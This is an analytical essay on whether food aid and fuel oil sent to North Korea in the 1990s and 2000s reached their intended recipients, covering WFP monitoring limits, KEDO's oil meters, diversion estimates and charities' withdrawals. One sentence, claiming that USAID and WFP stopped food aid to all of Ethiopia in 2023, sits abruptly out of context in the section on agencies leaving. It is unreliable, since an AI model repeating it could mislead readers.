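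Hall's comparison with other countries therefore leaves out the most important difference. Nelson told the hearing that WFP had much more freedom elsewhere to choose sites and make random checks. Visiting a random 5 percent of sites can reveal more than visiting 10 percent chosen by the government under inspection.

WFP could have avoided some of these problems by measuring the children instead of tracking the food. It took part in a nutritional survey in September 1998, but the government did not allow a second one, which could have shown whether children were getting healthier. WFP and Hall relied on visitors' observations that more children were attending schools that received food and that they looked healthier. This is reasonable evidence that a lot of food was reaching children, but it cannot show how much was going elsewhere. The children whom officials let visitors see may also have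 been better fed than the rest.

### The counties that closed after delivery

North Korea had 211 counties, and the number that WFP monitors could not enter fell from 174 in 1996 to 49 in 1999. WFP's agreements gave it the right to monitor food wherever the food went, so closed counties were not supposed to receive any.

In May 1998 the authorities trucked WFP food to 18 counties that they had agreed would be open, then refused to let the monitors in. They did the same in 26 counties that October. WFP told GAO that the North Korean military had blocked its monitors. At least 14,738 tonnes went to counties that closed in this way during 1998, which is about 1.6 percent of the food that had gone by truck by August 1999. WFP had paid or owed $7.6 million in fuel subsidies by then, which at $8 a tonne implies a total of at least 950,000 tonnes.

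Gilman valued the food at $5 million and said that North Korea had diverted it "to military counties". The evidence does not establish this. The food had gone to counties that the government had agreed to open, but the government then broke its promise to let monitors see what happened next. Hungry people there may have eaten the food as planned. But a government that meant to use it for something else would also close a county after the trucks had unloaded. WFP did not report the food as lost or stolen, and what happened to it is still unknown.

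The incidents also embarrassed the American government. The United States gave more than four-fifths of WFP's food for North Korea in 1998, so if the shipments were typical, about 12,000 of the 14,738 tonnes were American. In October 1998, the month of the second incident, the State Department said that American food was distributed only if it could be monitored.

WFP responded in two ways. First, it withheld the $117,901 fuel subsidy for the food, which was 2.4 cents per dollar of food on Gilman's valuation. This was barely a penalty, because WFP was only refusing to pay for trucking that had not met its terms, and the food stayed where it was.

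The second response was stronger. WFP said it introduced a rule called "no access, no food" in May 1998. Under this rule, it stopped delivering to counties its monitors could not enter and deducted those counties' share from the total it planned to send to the country. By Gilman's figure, a tonne of food was worth about $340, so losing the food would cost the country over forty times as much as losing an $8 subsidy.

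But WFP introduced the rule in May, and the second incident came in October. The rule could stop food from going to a county that was already closed, but it could not stop the authorities from closing a county after the trucks had unloaded. To deter that, WFP would have had to cut later deliveries by enough that the first one was not worth taking. WFP's policies did let the executive director withdraw assistance or ask for the food back.

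WFP did not always reduce the country's total food aid, either. When it could not get into nine counties in August 1999, it gave their food to pregnant women and nursing mothers in counties it could enter. This was humane, but it meant that the country as a whole lost no food by keeping the counties closed. Hungry people in those counties lost the food, though they had no say in whether monitors could come.

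### How each side explained the limits

WFP told GAO that there was no freedom of movement in North Korea, even for most North Koreans. It described the operation as essentially a government programme that WFP helped to run by giving advice, training officials and checking whether the systems worked. It also thought the government was coming to trust it, and the fall in the number of closed counties supports this. The Consortium reported progress too, with more monitors staying longer and travelling more widely. But although monitors could enter more counties, they had not gained much freedom inside them. In 1999, county officials were still choosing which schools and hospitals the monitors visited.

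The State Department and USAID accused GAO of using the most negative examples it could find. USAID said ample evidence showed that the proper amount of American food was reaching the people it was meant for. GAO replied in *Foreign Assistance* (1999) that its evidence came from WFP and the Consortium, the two bodies that knew most about the monitoring. GAO repeated its case in testimony at the October hearing.

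American officials and charities believed that most of the food was getting through. GAO had no evidence that they were wrong, but argued that nobody could verify it. WFP's own account supports GAO, and also makes USAID's claim about the "proper amount" hard to defend, since nobody had independently measured the amount.

North Korea's reasons are known only second-hand. It said closing counties was a matter of national security. It gave GAO about ten reasons for refusing the visas, and a member of the team summed them up as a claim that WFP was already monitoring the aid adequately. Lindborg said that outside monitoring was completely foreign to North Korean officials, who saw it as a security threat. WFP and American charities suggested that the closures were meant to stop foreigners from seeing the areas where hunger was worst.

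Security is a plausible reason for closing a county with military bases, especially when the United States, which provided most of the food, had 37,000 troops in South Korea. Security is a weaker reason for withholding the names of kindergartens in open counties or refusing a second survey of children's health. Those decisions make more sense if the government wanted to hide how severe the hunger was or where the food was going, but the evidence does not show which.

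### Meters on the fuel oil

North Korea accepted a different kind of monitoring for fuel oil it received as aid. Under the Agreed Framework, an October 1994 deal with the United States, it promised to freeze its nuclear reactors. In return, the United States promised to arrange for two new reactors of another type, and for 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was ready. North Korea was to use the oil only for heating and electricity. An international consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), bought most of the oil and monitored its use.

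GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) reports that KEDO installed flow meters on the pipes that fed the boilers at the seven plants allowed to burn the oil. Four plants had ultrasonic meters, which attach to the outside of a pipe and measure flow with sound waves. The other three had Coriolis meters, which engineers have to cut into the pipe but are more accurate when little oil is flowing. Even at low flow, an ultrasonic meter's error was only 1 to 3 percent of a plant's consumption.

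North Korean staff faxed the meter readings to KEDO every two weeks. From March 1997 KEDO also installed recorders that stored each day's figures, and its contractor downloaded them during announced visits two or three times a year. If a plant manager faxed a false figure, KEDO could catch it by checking the recorder's data. The food monitors had no comparable check, because North Korean officials wrote all the records the monitors used. The meters also kept running when no foreigner was there. They had cost about $2.4 million by April 1999, roughly 1 percent of what the oil had cost by that July.

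Oil was much easier to monitor than food because it went to seven plants instead of 43,000 institutions. It was also less tempting to divert. State Department officials said that extracting other fuels from it would be too inefficient to be worthwhile. However, there were reports that North Korea had resold some of the oil abroad.

The main weakness was the country's unstable electricity supply, which kept disabling the equipment. In 1998 the meters at Chongjin did not work at all, and those at the Pyongyang plant were out for 46 percent of the year. But the two plants that burned 71 percent of the oil had working meters almost all year. If each plant burned its oil at a steady rate, working meters measured at least three-quarters of the total. Neither KEDO nor its contractor found any sign of tampering.

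The meters could show how much oil a plant had burned, but not what had happened to the rest. Nobody monitored the oil in railcars, pipelines, storage tanks or open pits. About 110,000 tonnes should have been in storage at the end of June 1999, but GAO calculated this figure by subtracting the consumption that North Korea itself reported from the deliveries. According to *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, Jones's (1999) testimony for GAO, the State Department considered monitoring the storage sites but decided against it because the donated oil would have needed its own tanks and because the department thought the extra monitoring would add little.

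A meter also could not show who benefited from the electricity. A lawyer for GAO told the House Committee on International Relations that North Korea's pledge on the oil was very broad. It mentioned only heating and electricity, so a plant could presumably have supplied an army base without breaking the pledge.

A meter failure at Sonbong, the plant that burned over half of the oil, showed why an independent record was important. The meters were out from 18 January to 26 April 1999. In the previous six months, North Korea had reported burning about 10,700 tonnes there every two weeks. The figure rose to 17,300 tonnes during the outage and fell to 11,500 once the meters were working again. The contractor said that burning 17,300 tonnes would have required all three boilers to run continuously at near-record levels, when the plant normally used only one or two at a time.

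North Korean officials said that hydroelectric power had been short that winter, so the plant had to burn more oil, and that some oil had leaked from an open pit. A leak would have inflated the consumption figures because they were based on storage levels. Either explanation could be true, but consumption had not risen like this in the three previous winters, and KEDO could not verify the leak. Over the 14 weeks of the outage, the reported increase comes to about 46,000 tonnes, worth some $4.8 million at that year's costs. KEDO could tell from the increase when and where to ask questions, though it does not prove that North Korea diverted the oil. WFP had no independent food figures that could have revealed a similar change.

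The United States supplemented the meters with "national technical means", the diplomatic term for satellites and other intelligence tools. State Department officials acknowledged some evidence that North Korea had used perhaps 5 percent of the oil, or 75,000 tonnes, for unauthorised purposes. The estimate dates from when KEDO and the United States had delivered 1.5 million tonnes, so it probably leaves out most or all of the Sonbong outage.

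The department still maintained that it had no clear evidence of "significant" diversion. Jones told the hearing that the department had no fixed definition of the word. One official, who admitted that "you could drive a truck through" the term, had suggested to GAO that 100,000 tonnes in a single instance might count, or any oil given to the military.

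## Did food aid to North Korea reach the army?

In 1999, State Department officials and WFP told GAO that there was no evidence of significant diversions of food aid to North Korea's army or governing elite. The State Department also used the word "significant" about fuel oil. GAO called the evidence insufficient "either way" because monitors could check so little, and WFP's own staff hardly disagreed.

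Haggard and Noland estimated that 30 percent or more of the aid went to the military and political elite, to other undeserving groups, and to the market. That figure covers all of these combined, though it is often misread as the army's share alone. They think that large seizures happened on orders from the top, but they mainly suspect local officials and soldiers of diverting the aid.

Hazel Smith, who worked for WFP in North Korea in 2000 and 2001, is among those who dispute that food aid was diverted on a large scale. In *Overcoming Humanitarian Dilemmas in the DPRK (North Korea)* (2002), she reports that from the late 1990s the government gave the military and workers in key industries priority for food. The public distribution system then shared out the rest of the autumn harvest, which usually ran out by December or January. If so, the army would have been fed with or without foreign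 wheat. She also points out that only a tiny minority of agencies favoured withdrawing. That is weaker evidence, because an agency that thought a fifth of its food was being diverted might still have stayed to deliver the rest.

Feffer (2006), in *North Korea and the International Politics of Famine*, argues against the high estimates in more detail and concludes that the "meager evidence" points to no significant or systematic diversion. But GAO's objection applies here, because monitors who could not choose where to look would have found little evidence even if diversion had been common.

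### Did the army need the aid?

WFP's best argument was that the army had no reason to take WFP food. The army had first claim on the harvest, ran its own farms, and could use food from China and other countries. John Powell of WFP told Congress in 2002 that the army took what it wanted from the harvest "upfront, in full", as Korean rice. WFP mostly brought wheat, corn and protein biscuits. Another WFP official anonymously told Haggard and Noland about a bargain under which the military used Chinese aid, which let WFP keep claiming that its own food did not go directly to soldiers.

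The quantities make this believable. North Korea had about a million soldiers, and the UN put a person's minimum need at 167 kg of cereals a year, so the army needed at least 167,000 tonnes a year, or 334,000 tonnes at double rations. GAO reported a WFP estimate that China had sent more than 2 million tonnes of food since 1995, which works out at over 400,000 tonnes a year. On these figures, the government could have given every soldier twice the minimum without using any WFP food, although civilians also ate some of the food from China and outsiders did not know exactly what it contained.

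Defectors reported that some soldiers still went hungry. A military defector described malnutrition in the ranks as early as 1993 and said that commanders sometimes picked soldiers to raid government food stores. Another defector said that his son's unit had orders to forage, and that it took village stocks and robbed people's homes if the granaries were empty. When his son protested, he said, the soldiers shot him. From 1996 the army also posted "corn guards" on farms to stop farmers from hiding grain, but the guards were so hungry that farmers could bribe them with food. A defector whom Feffer quotes said that officers kept army supplies for their own families.

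Feffer takes the hunger among soldiers as a sign that the government shared food more equally than its critics allege. That may be partly right, but the soldiers' hunger also weakens WFP's argument, which assumes that the army already had all the food it wanted. Hungry soldiers posted near a county warehouse had a strong reason to take wheat even if they preferred rice. The high command probably had little need for foreign aid, but some of its units badly needed food. This fits what Haggard and Noland call "decentralized diversion", in which lower-level officials and soldiers take food because the centre has failed to supply them. They add that many of these soldiers were conscripts serving long terms in harsh conditions, so some of the food that reached the army probably fed hungry people.

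### How Haggard and Noland reach 30 percent

Haggard and Noland's headline figure of 30 percent is based on estimates rather than measurement. They consider the most reliable evidence to be private conversations in which several aid workers estimated the diversion from their own organisations' programmes at between 10 and 30 percent. Haggard and Noland reason that earlier losses could have been higher, because monitoring had improved over the years. They therefore use the top of the range, with an allowance for worse years.

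Outsiders cannot check these conversations. According to Feffer, some interviewees spoke of diversion, others of loss, and others of "taxes" paid to officials. Richard Ragan, who ran WFP's North Korean operation, said food aid programmes around the world commonly lose about 10 percent. The aid workers' range would then run from the usual loss to three times that.

Another figure, 50 percent, comes from the South Korean charity Good Friends. According to Haggard and Noland, the charity claimed to have information from an internal North Korean document on how to allocate South Korean food aid. The document gave 30 percent to the armed forces, 10 percent to special government offices, 10 percent to munitions plants and other state firms, and the other 50 percent to the public distribution system. Feffer says that Good Friends had a single eyewitness, and that its figure covered all foreign food,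 including Chinese aid. China attached no conditions to its aid, so soldiers who ate it were not diverting anything. These accounts differ so much that it is hard to tell what the 50 percent refers to. Haggard and Noland could not confirm the document, and they accept that even South Korea placed few conditions on its food.

Their case also rests on how profitable diversion was. In 1998 a kilo of rice cost 0.08 won through the public distribution system and 77 won in the market, more than 960 times as much, so an official could get rich by moving a few sacks from a warehouse to a trader. They also note that large American retailers with electronic stock control lose about 2 percent of their goods to theft, and find it hard to believe that some forty foreigners who spoke no Korean could keep losses that low across 40,000 sites. These are good reasons to reject any claim that almost nothing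 went missing, but they are as consistent with a loss of 10 percent as with one of 30. The incentive also fell sharply after the government raised official prices in July 2002, when market rice cost only three or four times the official price. Losses therefore probably varied widely from year to year, which a single estimate for the whole decade doesn't show.

Finally, they checked whether their estimate fitted what they knew about the country's food supply from 1999 to 2003:

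1. They added up the harvest, imports and aid.
2. They subtracted the grain that farmers kept for themselves.
3. They subtracted what the public distribution system and WFP's food-for-work projects should have handed out, after assuming that between 10 and 50 percent of the other aid had leaked away.
4. They treated whatever was left as food that people got through markets.

If 10 percent of aid was diverted, consumers got an estimated 42 percent of their food from markets; if 50 percent was diverted, they got 52 percent. Both estimates fit WFP surveys and refugee accounts in which markets had become a major source of food. But the diversion rates were assumptions, and North Korean statistics are too poor for a ten-point difference in the results to mean much. These estimates show that heavy diversion was possible, but light diversion fits the surveys and refugee accounts nearly as well.

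The choice between 10 and 30 percent matters because the operation was so large. Hazel Smith puts American food aid from 1995 to 2002 at 1.8 million tonnes. Ten percent of that is 180,000 tonnes and 30 percent is 540,000. The difference, 360,000 tonnes, would cover the minimum grain needs of more than two million people for a year.

### What refugees and hidden cameras recorded

In a refugee survey that Haggard and Noland cite, only 62.7 percent of respondents knew that foreign food aid existed, and only 7.2 percent of those said they had received any. When asked who mainly received it, 98.1 percent said the military.

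These numbers cannot measure diversion. According to Feffer, most North Koreans who fled to China came from the northeast. WFP's food reached the east coast only in 1997 and 1998, and that region got about a fifth of the food, although a third of the population lived there. Northeasterners would therefore have seen less aid than the average North Korean even if nobody had stolen any. Many respondents may also have eaten foreign grain without knowing where it came from. By Haggard and Noland's own calculation, aid made up 78 percent of what the public distribution system handed out.

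The 98.1 percent figure measures respondents' opinions about where the food went. Some had probably seen soldiers with it, but few could have known the national pattern. Haggard and Noland say that the survey does not prove diversion and that the sample was not representative. They still conclude from it that nearly 40 percent of "the population" had not heard of the aid, which goes further than the sample allows. The survey is much better evidence of how well the government controlled information than of diversion.

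The market videos are harder to dismiss. RENK, a Japanese group, supported North Koreans who filmed markets with cameras hidden in bags. A film from August 2003 showed sacks marked as aid from South Korea, the United States and WFP on sale in the northern city of Hyesan. Aid agencies replied that North Koreans reused empty sacks, and Anthony Banbury of WFP said people had even turned them into tablecloths.

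That explanation is less convincing for a film made in Chongjin, on the northeast coast, in July 2004. It showed unopened sacks, and open ones whose contents matched their labels. The rice cost 430 won a kilo, about ten times the official price. Sellers said the food had come from abroad after a train explosion at Ryongchon, a long way off near the Chinese border. Haggard and Noland think the food could not have travelled that far without help from fairly senior soldiers or officials. Someone might have resealed the sacks, but the sellers' statements make it likely that at least some of the food was aid. The film doesn't show how much aid traders were selling across the country, or who first sold it to them.

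### Who ate the food that was sold?

Food that an official sells to a trader still gets eaten, often by someone who is hungry. Haggard and Noland examine who gains and who loses from such sales. If an official steals and sells grain meant for an orphanage, the orphans lose all of it because they have no money to replace it, while the seller and the buyers gain. But much of the aid was for households that also bought food in markets. When officials sold this aid, the extra supply lowered the market price, which helped everyone who bought food there. Farmers who sold grain got less for it, and the intended recipients had to buy food that donors had meant them to have free.

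The price of rice fell from 77 won a kilo in 1998 to 46.6 in 2000, and Haggard and Noland think diverted aid probably contributed. Its effect is hard to measure because aid that reached its intended recipients would also have reduced demand in the markets. The benefit of lower prices was also local, since traders could not easily move grain between regions. People in a town where officials sold aid might have eaten better while the intended recipients in another county got nothing. Those with no money were worst off in both places.

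Some food went to other needy people without being sold. Feffer writes that a European charity sent special milk for malnourished children in provincial hospitals, but officials sent it to baby homes instead. Erica Kang of Good Friends told him that some food aid reached the political prison camps because North Koreans considered it the worst food available. Prisoners were among the hungriest people in the country, although feeding them foreign grain also saved the state money. So even if 30 percent of the aid was diverted, hungry people may have lost less than that, and the army may have gained less.

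### The beef tin and later allegations

The best-known physical evidence is a label from a tin of beef. In September 1996 a North Korean submarine ran aground off South Korea during an infiltration mission, and the following August American naval officers found the half-burned label on board. According to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 17 October, 1997*, it read "food for relief, in the name of Christ" and named Mennonite churches in Virginia as the donors.

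*The tin-cup tyranny*, an article in the American Christian magazine WORLD, treats the label as proof of what many had feared. Ray Brubacher of the Mennonite Central Committee, which had shipped the beef, told the magazine that an early consignment had apparently gone to the military but that monitoring had since improved. The charity kept sending meat, and Voice of America reported in 2006 that the charity had shipped more than 450 tons to North Korea in three years, in partnership with WFP.

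The label is good evidence that at least one tin reached a naval vessel, and even Feffer calls it a clear example of diversion. But nobody knows whether the crew got the beef from naval stores, stole it or bought it in a market. Beef is also a poor guide to what happened to grain. WORLD's *Where's the beef?* reports that none of the 20,000 tonnes of food that reached North Korea in October 1997 contained meat, so a tin of beef would have been unusually tempting. Investigators could trace the beef only because the churches had put their own labels on the tins, so nobody would have known if the crew had been eating donated wheat.

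WORLD also reports a larger case, in which North Korean soldiers seized 1,000 tons of corn that a Buddhist group had given to a border community, enough to meet the minimum needs of about 6,000 people for a year. The claim may be true, but the only source the magazine gives is an intelligence report from South Korea, which was still technically at war with the North.

American politicians made broader allegations, usually with less detail. In August 1997 Representative Jane Harman and six other members of the House intelligence committee spent a weekend in Pyongyang. The Associated Press's *N. Korea Military, Elite May Have Diverted Food Aid* (1997) quotes her as saying that some aid had "probably" reached the military and the elite. Her reason was that the government ran the distribution system and could easily divert food, which doesn't show that it did.

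In 2001 Jean Ziegler, the UN's special rapporteur on the right to food, went much further, writing that the army, the secret services and the government were diverting most of the aid. WFP's director, Catherine Bertini, asked him to retract the claim because she feared that donors would stop giving. According to Feffer, Ziegler had relied largely on documents from the French charity Action Contre la Faim, which said that the most vulnerable people were outside the public distribution network. That is a serious failure of relief, but not evidence that soldiers were eating the food. Ziegler later qualified his statement.

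In 1997, after his third visit to North Korea, Tony Hall said he was convinced that aid was getting through without diversion to the military, and in 1999 he attacked GAO's report. But in February 2003, as American ambassador to the UN food agencies in Rome, he told Reuters that "we continue to hear that our food is being diverted to the military" (*Food aid said diverted to N.Korea military*, 2003).

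The United States and North Korea were then in a political standoff, and American contributions to WFP's work there had fallen from $185 million in 2000 to $63 million in 2002. Hall had defended the programme for years, and in the same interview he urged Japan to give more. This makes it more likely that he was passing on reports that worried him, rather than making an excuse for the cuts. He said the reports came from individuals and private organisations but gave no places or amounts, so they add little to what is known about the scale of diversion.

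### Did aid free grain and money for the army?

The army could have benefited even if it received none of the aid. Robert Manning and James Przystup, two specialists on Korea, argued in WORLD that feeding civilians with foreign food allows more of the domestic harvest to go to soldiers. Feffer, who doubts that much aid was diverted, finds this plausible. The government could also stop buying grain abroad and keep the money.

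A hypothetical country illustrates the two effects. It harvests 1,000 tonnes of grain, and its government buys another 100 tonnes abroad. The army takes 200 tonnes first. Donors then send 200 tonnes of aid, all of which reaches hungry civilians.

| Invented case | Bought abroad | Eaten by the army | Eaten by civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 100 | 200 | 900 |
| Aid arrives and nothing else changes | 100 | 200 | 1,100 |
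| The government also stops buying grain | 0 | 200 | 1,000 |
| It stops buying, and the army takes 100 tonnes more of the harvest | 0 | 300 | 900 |

In the last case, civilians eat no more than they did without aid. The army has 100 tonnes more, and the government has saved the price of another 100 tonnes. Monitors who followed the donated sacks would report no diversion.

The evidence that North Korea saved money in this way is fairly good. Haggard and Noland found that its commercial grain imports rose somewhat when the famine began, then fell as aid grew. The economist Wonhyuk Lim objects that the whole economy was shrinking and that imports of all kinds fell. Haggard and Noland reply that food imports fell much further than other imports, and stayed flat when total imports later recovered. The second point is stronger, because a lack of foreign currency could explain why the government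 cut its grain purchases, but doesn't explain as well why it didn't increase them when it could import more of other things.

According to Feffer, Lim also argues that planners who expected aid saw no need to import a surplus. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the government was trying to starve its people, but accepting it means accepting that aid replaced purchases.

It is harder to say how much of North Korea's commercial food imports the aid replaced. In the early 1990s, commercial grain imports varied by as much as 500,000 tonnes from year to year. Haggard and Noland use 1993 as their baseline, which was probably a high year, because Feffer says food imports had been rising since 1986. A lower baseline would mean the government saved less. Haggard and Noland also admit that donors would probably have sent less food if North Korea had kept buying it.

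Cost alone would not have ruled out continued purchases, though they would have been a heavy expense for a poor country. North Korea imported $570 million of goods in the first half of 1997, according to the Nautilus Institute. At $340 a tonne, the value of American food aid implied by Gilman's figures, 300,000 tonnes of grain would have cost about $102 million, or roughly 9 percent of a year's imports at the first-half rate.

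A different objection is that a government indifferent to hunger might not have bought the grain without the aid. If so, it had no purchases to cancel, and the aid added to what civilians ate. But North Korea bought grain before the aid came, and it asked Japan and South Korea for food despite its hostility to both, so it was not completely indifferent. It may have cared mainly about the capital and the workers it needed most. In that case, aid saved it money only to the extent that donors fed people it would otherwise have fed itself.

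WFP staff confirmed to Haggard and Noland that when children in some households received WFP food at school, the public distribution system cut their families' rations by the same amount. This freed state grain for other people, but nobody has shown who received it. It may have gone to soldiers, or it may equally have gone to families whose rations would otherwise have run out.

The same uncertainty affects the claim that aid released part of the harvest to the army. A government that did not care about civilians would have given its soldiers as much grain as they wanted, with or without aid. Aid could increase the army's share only if the government had been reserving some grain for civilians. Testing this would require knowing how much the army took before and after the aid arrived, or whether its stores grew over that period. Published estimates of those stores range from 400,000 to 1.5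 million tonnes, which is too wide a range to show whether they were growing.

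## What happened when agencies left or donors stopped the aid?

Nobody could establish how much aid the North Korean army was getting, so each agency had to decide whether to keep working without knowing. Most stayed, but Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), whose French branch Ethiopia had expelled in 1985, left at the end of September 1998, and several other charities left over the next two years. None was large enough for its departure to hurt the government much. WFP and the United States had more bargaining power because they controlled hundreds of thousands of tonnes of food. In 2023, USAID and WFP stopped food aid to all of Ethiopia.

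### Why MSF left North Korea

MSF signed a one-year agreement with the North Korean government in July 1997. By the time it left, it was supplying about 1,400 clinics and hospitals with medicines and had cared for about 14,000 children in 64 feeding centres. Binet (2026) reports in *MSF and North Korea 1995-1998* that MSF's 13 foreign staff worked under close surveillance. They could neither assess needs for themselves nor check where their supplies went.

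In November 1997 MSF's team began to notice children who were much sicker than the others in the feeding centres. MSF estimated that about a quarter of the children in the programmes it could visit in South Pyongan province were orphans or abandoned, and many had been starving on the streets. Local officials admitted there were many such children, but the central government said there were none. MSF believed the authorities were holding more of these children in places its staff had never seen, and the government refused to let them look.

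Refugees gave MSF a second reason for concern. In the spring and summer of 1998, its staff in China interviewed about twenty North Koreans near the border, who described mass hunger and said that aid went first to soldiers and officials. MSF's team inside North Korea had seen nothing on that scale. Pim de Graaf of MSF's Dutch branch concluded that either the government had hidden a disaster from his staff or the refugees' accounts were false. But the refugees and the staff may both have been describing what they saw, since two-thirds of the refugees came from the north and the staff mostly saw people whom officials had brought into state institutions.

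The agreement expired that summer. According to MSF's *Chronology of Events 1995-1998* (2026), the government extended it by one month on 24 July and proposed that MSF supply raw materials for North Korea's drug factories. Eric Goemaere, who ran MSF's Belgian branch, said the government also wanted MSF to pull its teams out of the provinces and stop distributing medicines. The Dutch branch suggested that MSF stay and seek better access, but set a threshold for leaving. On 13 August, MSF's programme managers decided to close the mission.

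MSF (1998) said in a press release that it had been "forced to pull out". François Jean, a researcher at MSF's French foundation, was more precise when he told a newspaper that MSF had been thanked and dismissed. The government no longer wanted foreign doctors in the provinces, so MSF had little to gain by threatening to withdraw them.

### What MSF's departure achieved

MSF asked donor governments to review their aid and insist on free access. Goemaere hoped that this pressure would let organisations like his return. Jean wanted humanitarian aid to stop, and said that if governments wanted to send food to keep North Korea stable, they should call it economic aid. According to Goemaere, Marcel Roux, who had led the work on the border, thought donors should instead send so much food that some would be left for civilians after the army had eaten. Goemaere later admitted that outsiders must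 have wondered whether MSF knew what it wanted.

Donors changed their aid very little when MSF left North Korea. The US State Department asked North Korea to fix the access problem so that MSF could resume work, but said the departure would not affect the 300,000 tonnes of food it had just promised. On the day MSF announced it was leaving, the United States also confirmed that it would pay for more fuel oil under the nuclear deal. A few weeks later, the Irish charity Concern said it would more than double its spending in North Korea to $2 million. North Korea called MSF's accusations "incoherent" and blamed hostile forces.

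The government therefore lost a supplier of medicine but kept the food, which was worth far more. The hospitals were worse off. MSF had found surgeons operating without anaesthetic and nurses making drips out of beer bottles, and Goemaere expected those conditions to return. De Graaf came to think MSF's public statements had been "completely useless". Anne-Marie Huby, who ran MSF's British branch, thought they had made people ask why so much aid was having so little effect. She may have been right about public opinion, but the American response supports de Graaf.

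MSF also looked for a way to bring in food from China without going through the government. The most experienced group it found, the Korean Buddhist Sharing Movement, had moved only 271 tonnes across the border in a year, enough to feed about 1,600 people for a year at the UN's minimum ration. It moved the food in loads of about ten tonnes, and people involved told MSF that larger loads risked ending up in the state's distribution system. The cross-border operation from Sudan had been far larger because rebels held the land on the other side. North Korea had no rebel-held territory, so an agency that left the government side had almost nowhere else to work.

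### The other charities that left

Another French medical charity, Médecins du Monde, had already left in June 1998 when its agreement was not renewed, though money problems reportedly contributed. Oxfam left in December 1999, Action Against Hunger in March 2000, and CARE, which worked through the consortium of American charities, in June 2000. Smith also lists HelpAge International, which had funding difficulties too, and Catholic Relief Services, which gave much the same reasons for leaving as CARE.

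Action Against Hunger had the most detailed evidence. It supported nurseries and kindergartens in North Hamgyong, a province in the far northeast, and kept five foreign staff there. They found that fewer than 1 percent of children in the nurseries they monitored were malnourished, while the 1998 national survey had found nearly 16 percent. North Hamgyong was one of the hungriest provinces, so its rate should have been higher than the national one.

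The food may explain some of this gap, since children in nurseries received it. But several nursery directors said their malnourished children were too ill or weak to attend. Staff also saw starving children in the streets, and in July 1999 they found that more than 20 percent of the 380 children in two orphanages were malnourished, most of them severely. In October 1999 the charity offered to set up a treatment unit in an orphanage, but the government refused.

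There was also reason to doubt the official lists. In 1998 the authorities reported that 205,000 children attended the province's nurseries and kindergartens, but in 1999 they reported 157,000 for the same districts. If the second number was right, the first was about 31 percent too high, close to what European Commission officials had suspected.

Action Against Hunger then proposed soup kitchens in the streets of Chongjin, the provincial capital, where any hungry child could come. According to Smith, the government accepted the kitchens but rejected the charity's plan for monitoring them, and the charity left. Humanitarian Practice Network's *Manipulating humanitarian crisis in North Korea* uses the charity's findings to criticize the UN agencies, arguing that even if all their food reached the schools and hospitals, the hungriest people were outside them. This is a stronger argument for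 leaving than the claim that soldiers were eating the food, because it holds even if nobody diverted any. The food in the nurseries was not necessarily wasted, though, because some of the children there might have starved without it.

Oxfam had a narrower dispute, over whether it could test the water its project was supposed to clean. *Oxfam suspends North Korean mission*, in The Irish Times, reports an Oxfam official's statement that restrictions had made it impossible to assess whether the work was effective. But Oxfam's country director told Smith that by the time the team left, the government had agreed to almost everything Oxfam had asked for. The concession came too late to change the decision to leave. It is one of the few signs that the prospect of a departure influenced North Korean officials, though it rests on one man's account.

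CARE said it wanted to move from emergency food aid to longer-term work because the food crisis had eased. After nearly four years of talks, it concluded that it would not get the access this work needed. An essay in the Nautilus Institute's *CARE's Withdrawal from North Korea* objected that such a public judgment would influence other organisations before anyone had published the evidence on what the American charities had achieved.

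### The case for staying

By 2002, five charities with offices in North Korea had left and six others had arrived. David Morton, who represented WFP and coordinated the UN's humanitarian work there, accepted that the country did not meet the minimum conditions for aid. But he told Smith that conditions would certainly not improve "if we all simply pull out", and that he had no doubt the aid had saved many lives. Smith agreed, though she also recorded many of the restrictions that WFP's critics complained about.

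She could point to several improvements. By 2001 WFP's staff were making about 400 visits a month, up from 300 in 1999. In 1998 the government had barred MSF from the orphanages in Pyongsong, but in 2000 and 2001 agencies jointly surveyed all the provincial orphanages and baby homes. They also shared their findings, which MSF's agreement had forbidden. The government had also agreed to a second nutritional survey after years of refusing.

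The area open to monitors hardly grew, however. Smith reports that 163 of 206 counties were open in October 2001. The 43 closed counties held about 18 percent of the population. About 162 counties had been open in 1999, and WFP reported 171 of 210 in October 1998. The large increase in access came before most of the charities left. Staying on brought better access inside the open counties but opened few new ones. Monitors still had to request visits a week in advance.

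The cause of the improvements is unclear. The agencies that stayed credited patience and growing trust. The government may also have worried that more agencies would leave, as MSF and Oxfam did. In November 1998, two months after MSF left, the remaining agencies issued a common set of principles that they had worked out with North Korean officials, including one that aid would go only to areas they could enter. They also issued joint complaints. Concern signed one in 1999 that accused the government of obstructing the agencies' work, though Concern had no intention of leaving. When all the agencies made the same demand, the government could not simply replace one with a less demanding one.

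### Fewer monitors for less food

In 2005 North Korea told WFP to end its emergency aid, saying that harvests had improved. WFP was then feeding more than six million people. The government could take this risk partly because it had other suppliers. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, reported that China was widely believed to have given even more food than the United States, and that it sent the food directly to North Korea instead of through WFP. *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (2009), a report by the Service, adds that China had no known system for monitoring its aid. South Korea, another large donor, also asked for little monitoring. Smith found that South Korean charities cared less about detailed monitoring because they saw aid partly as a way of making peace.

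WFP negotiated for months, sending its second-in-command, Jean-Jacques Graisse, to Pyongyang in March 2006, and reached an agreement in May. North Korea let WFP return with 10 foreign staff instead of 32, and with no offices outside the capital. WFP insisted on supplying food only where it could monitor the aid. According to Space War's *North Korea Aid Dilemma*, its regional director, Tony Banbury, said WFP had cut the amount of food because the government wanted less on-site monitoring.

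In May 2008 the United States offered North Korea 500,000 tonnes of food over a year, with about 80 percent to go through WFP and the rest through American charities. North Korea then accepted many more monitors. The table compares the terms for WFP's part of the work.

| | Before the 2005 order | 2006 agreement | 2008 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food per year, in tonnes | 500,000 | 75,000 | 400,000 |
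| Foreign WFP staff | 32 | 10 | About 60 |
| Counties | 163 (in 2001) | 30 by June 2006 | 128 |
| People WFP planned to feed, or was feeding | Over 6 million | 1.9 million | Over 5 million |

The figure of about 60 staff is the 10 allowed under the earlier agreement plus the "nearly 50" extra workers reported in UN News' *New agreement paves way for increased UN food delivery to DPR Korea* (2008). On these numbers, each foreign staff member covered about 15,600 tonnes a year before 2005, 7,500 under the 2006 terms and 6,700 under the 2008 terms. WFP gave up most of its programme in 2006, but it did not accept less supervision per tonne delivered. These ratios are only a rough guide to what staff could check, because not all of them were monitors and losing the regional offices must have slowed travel.

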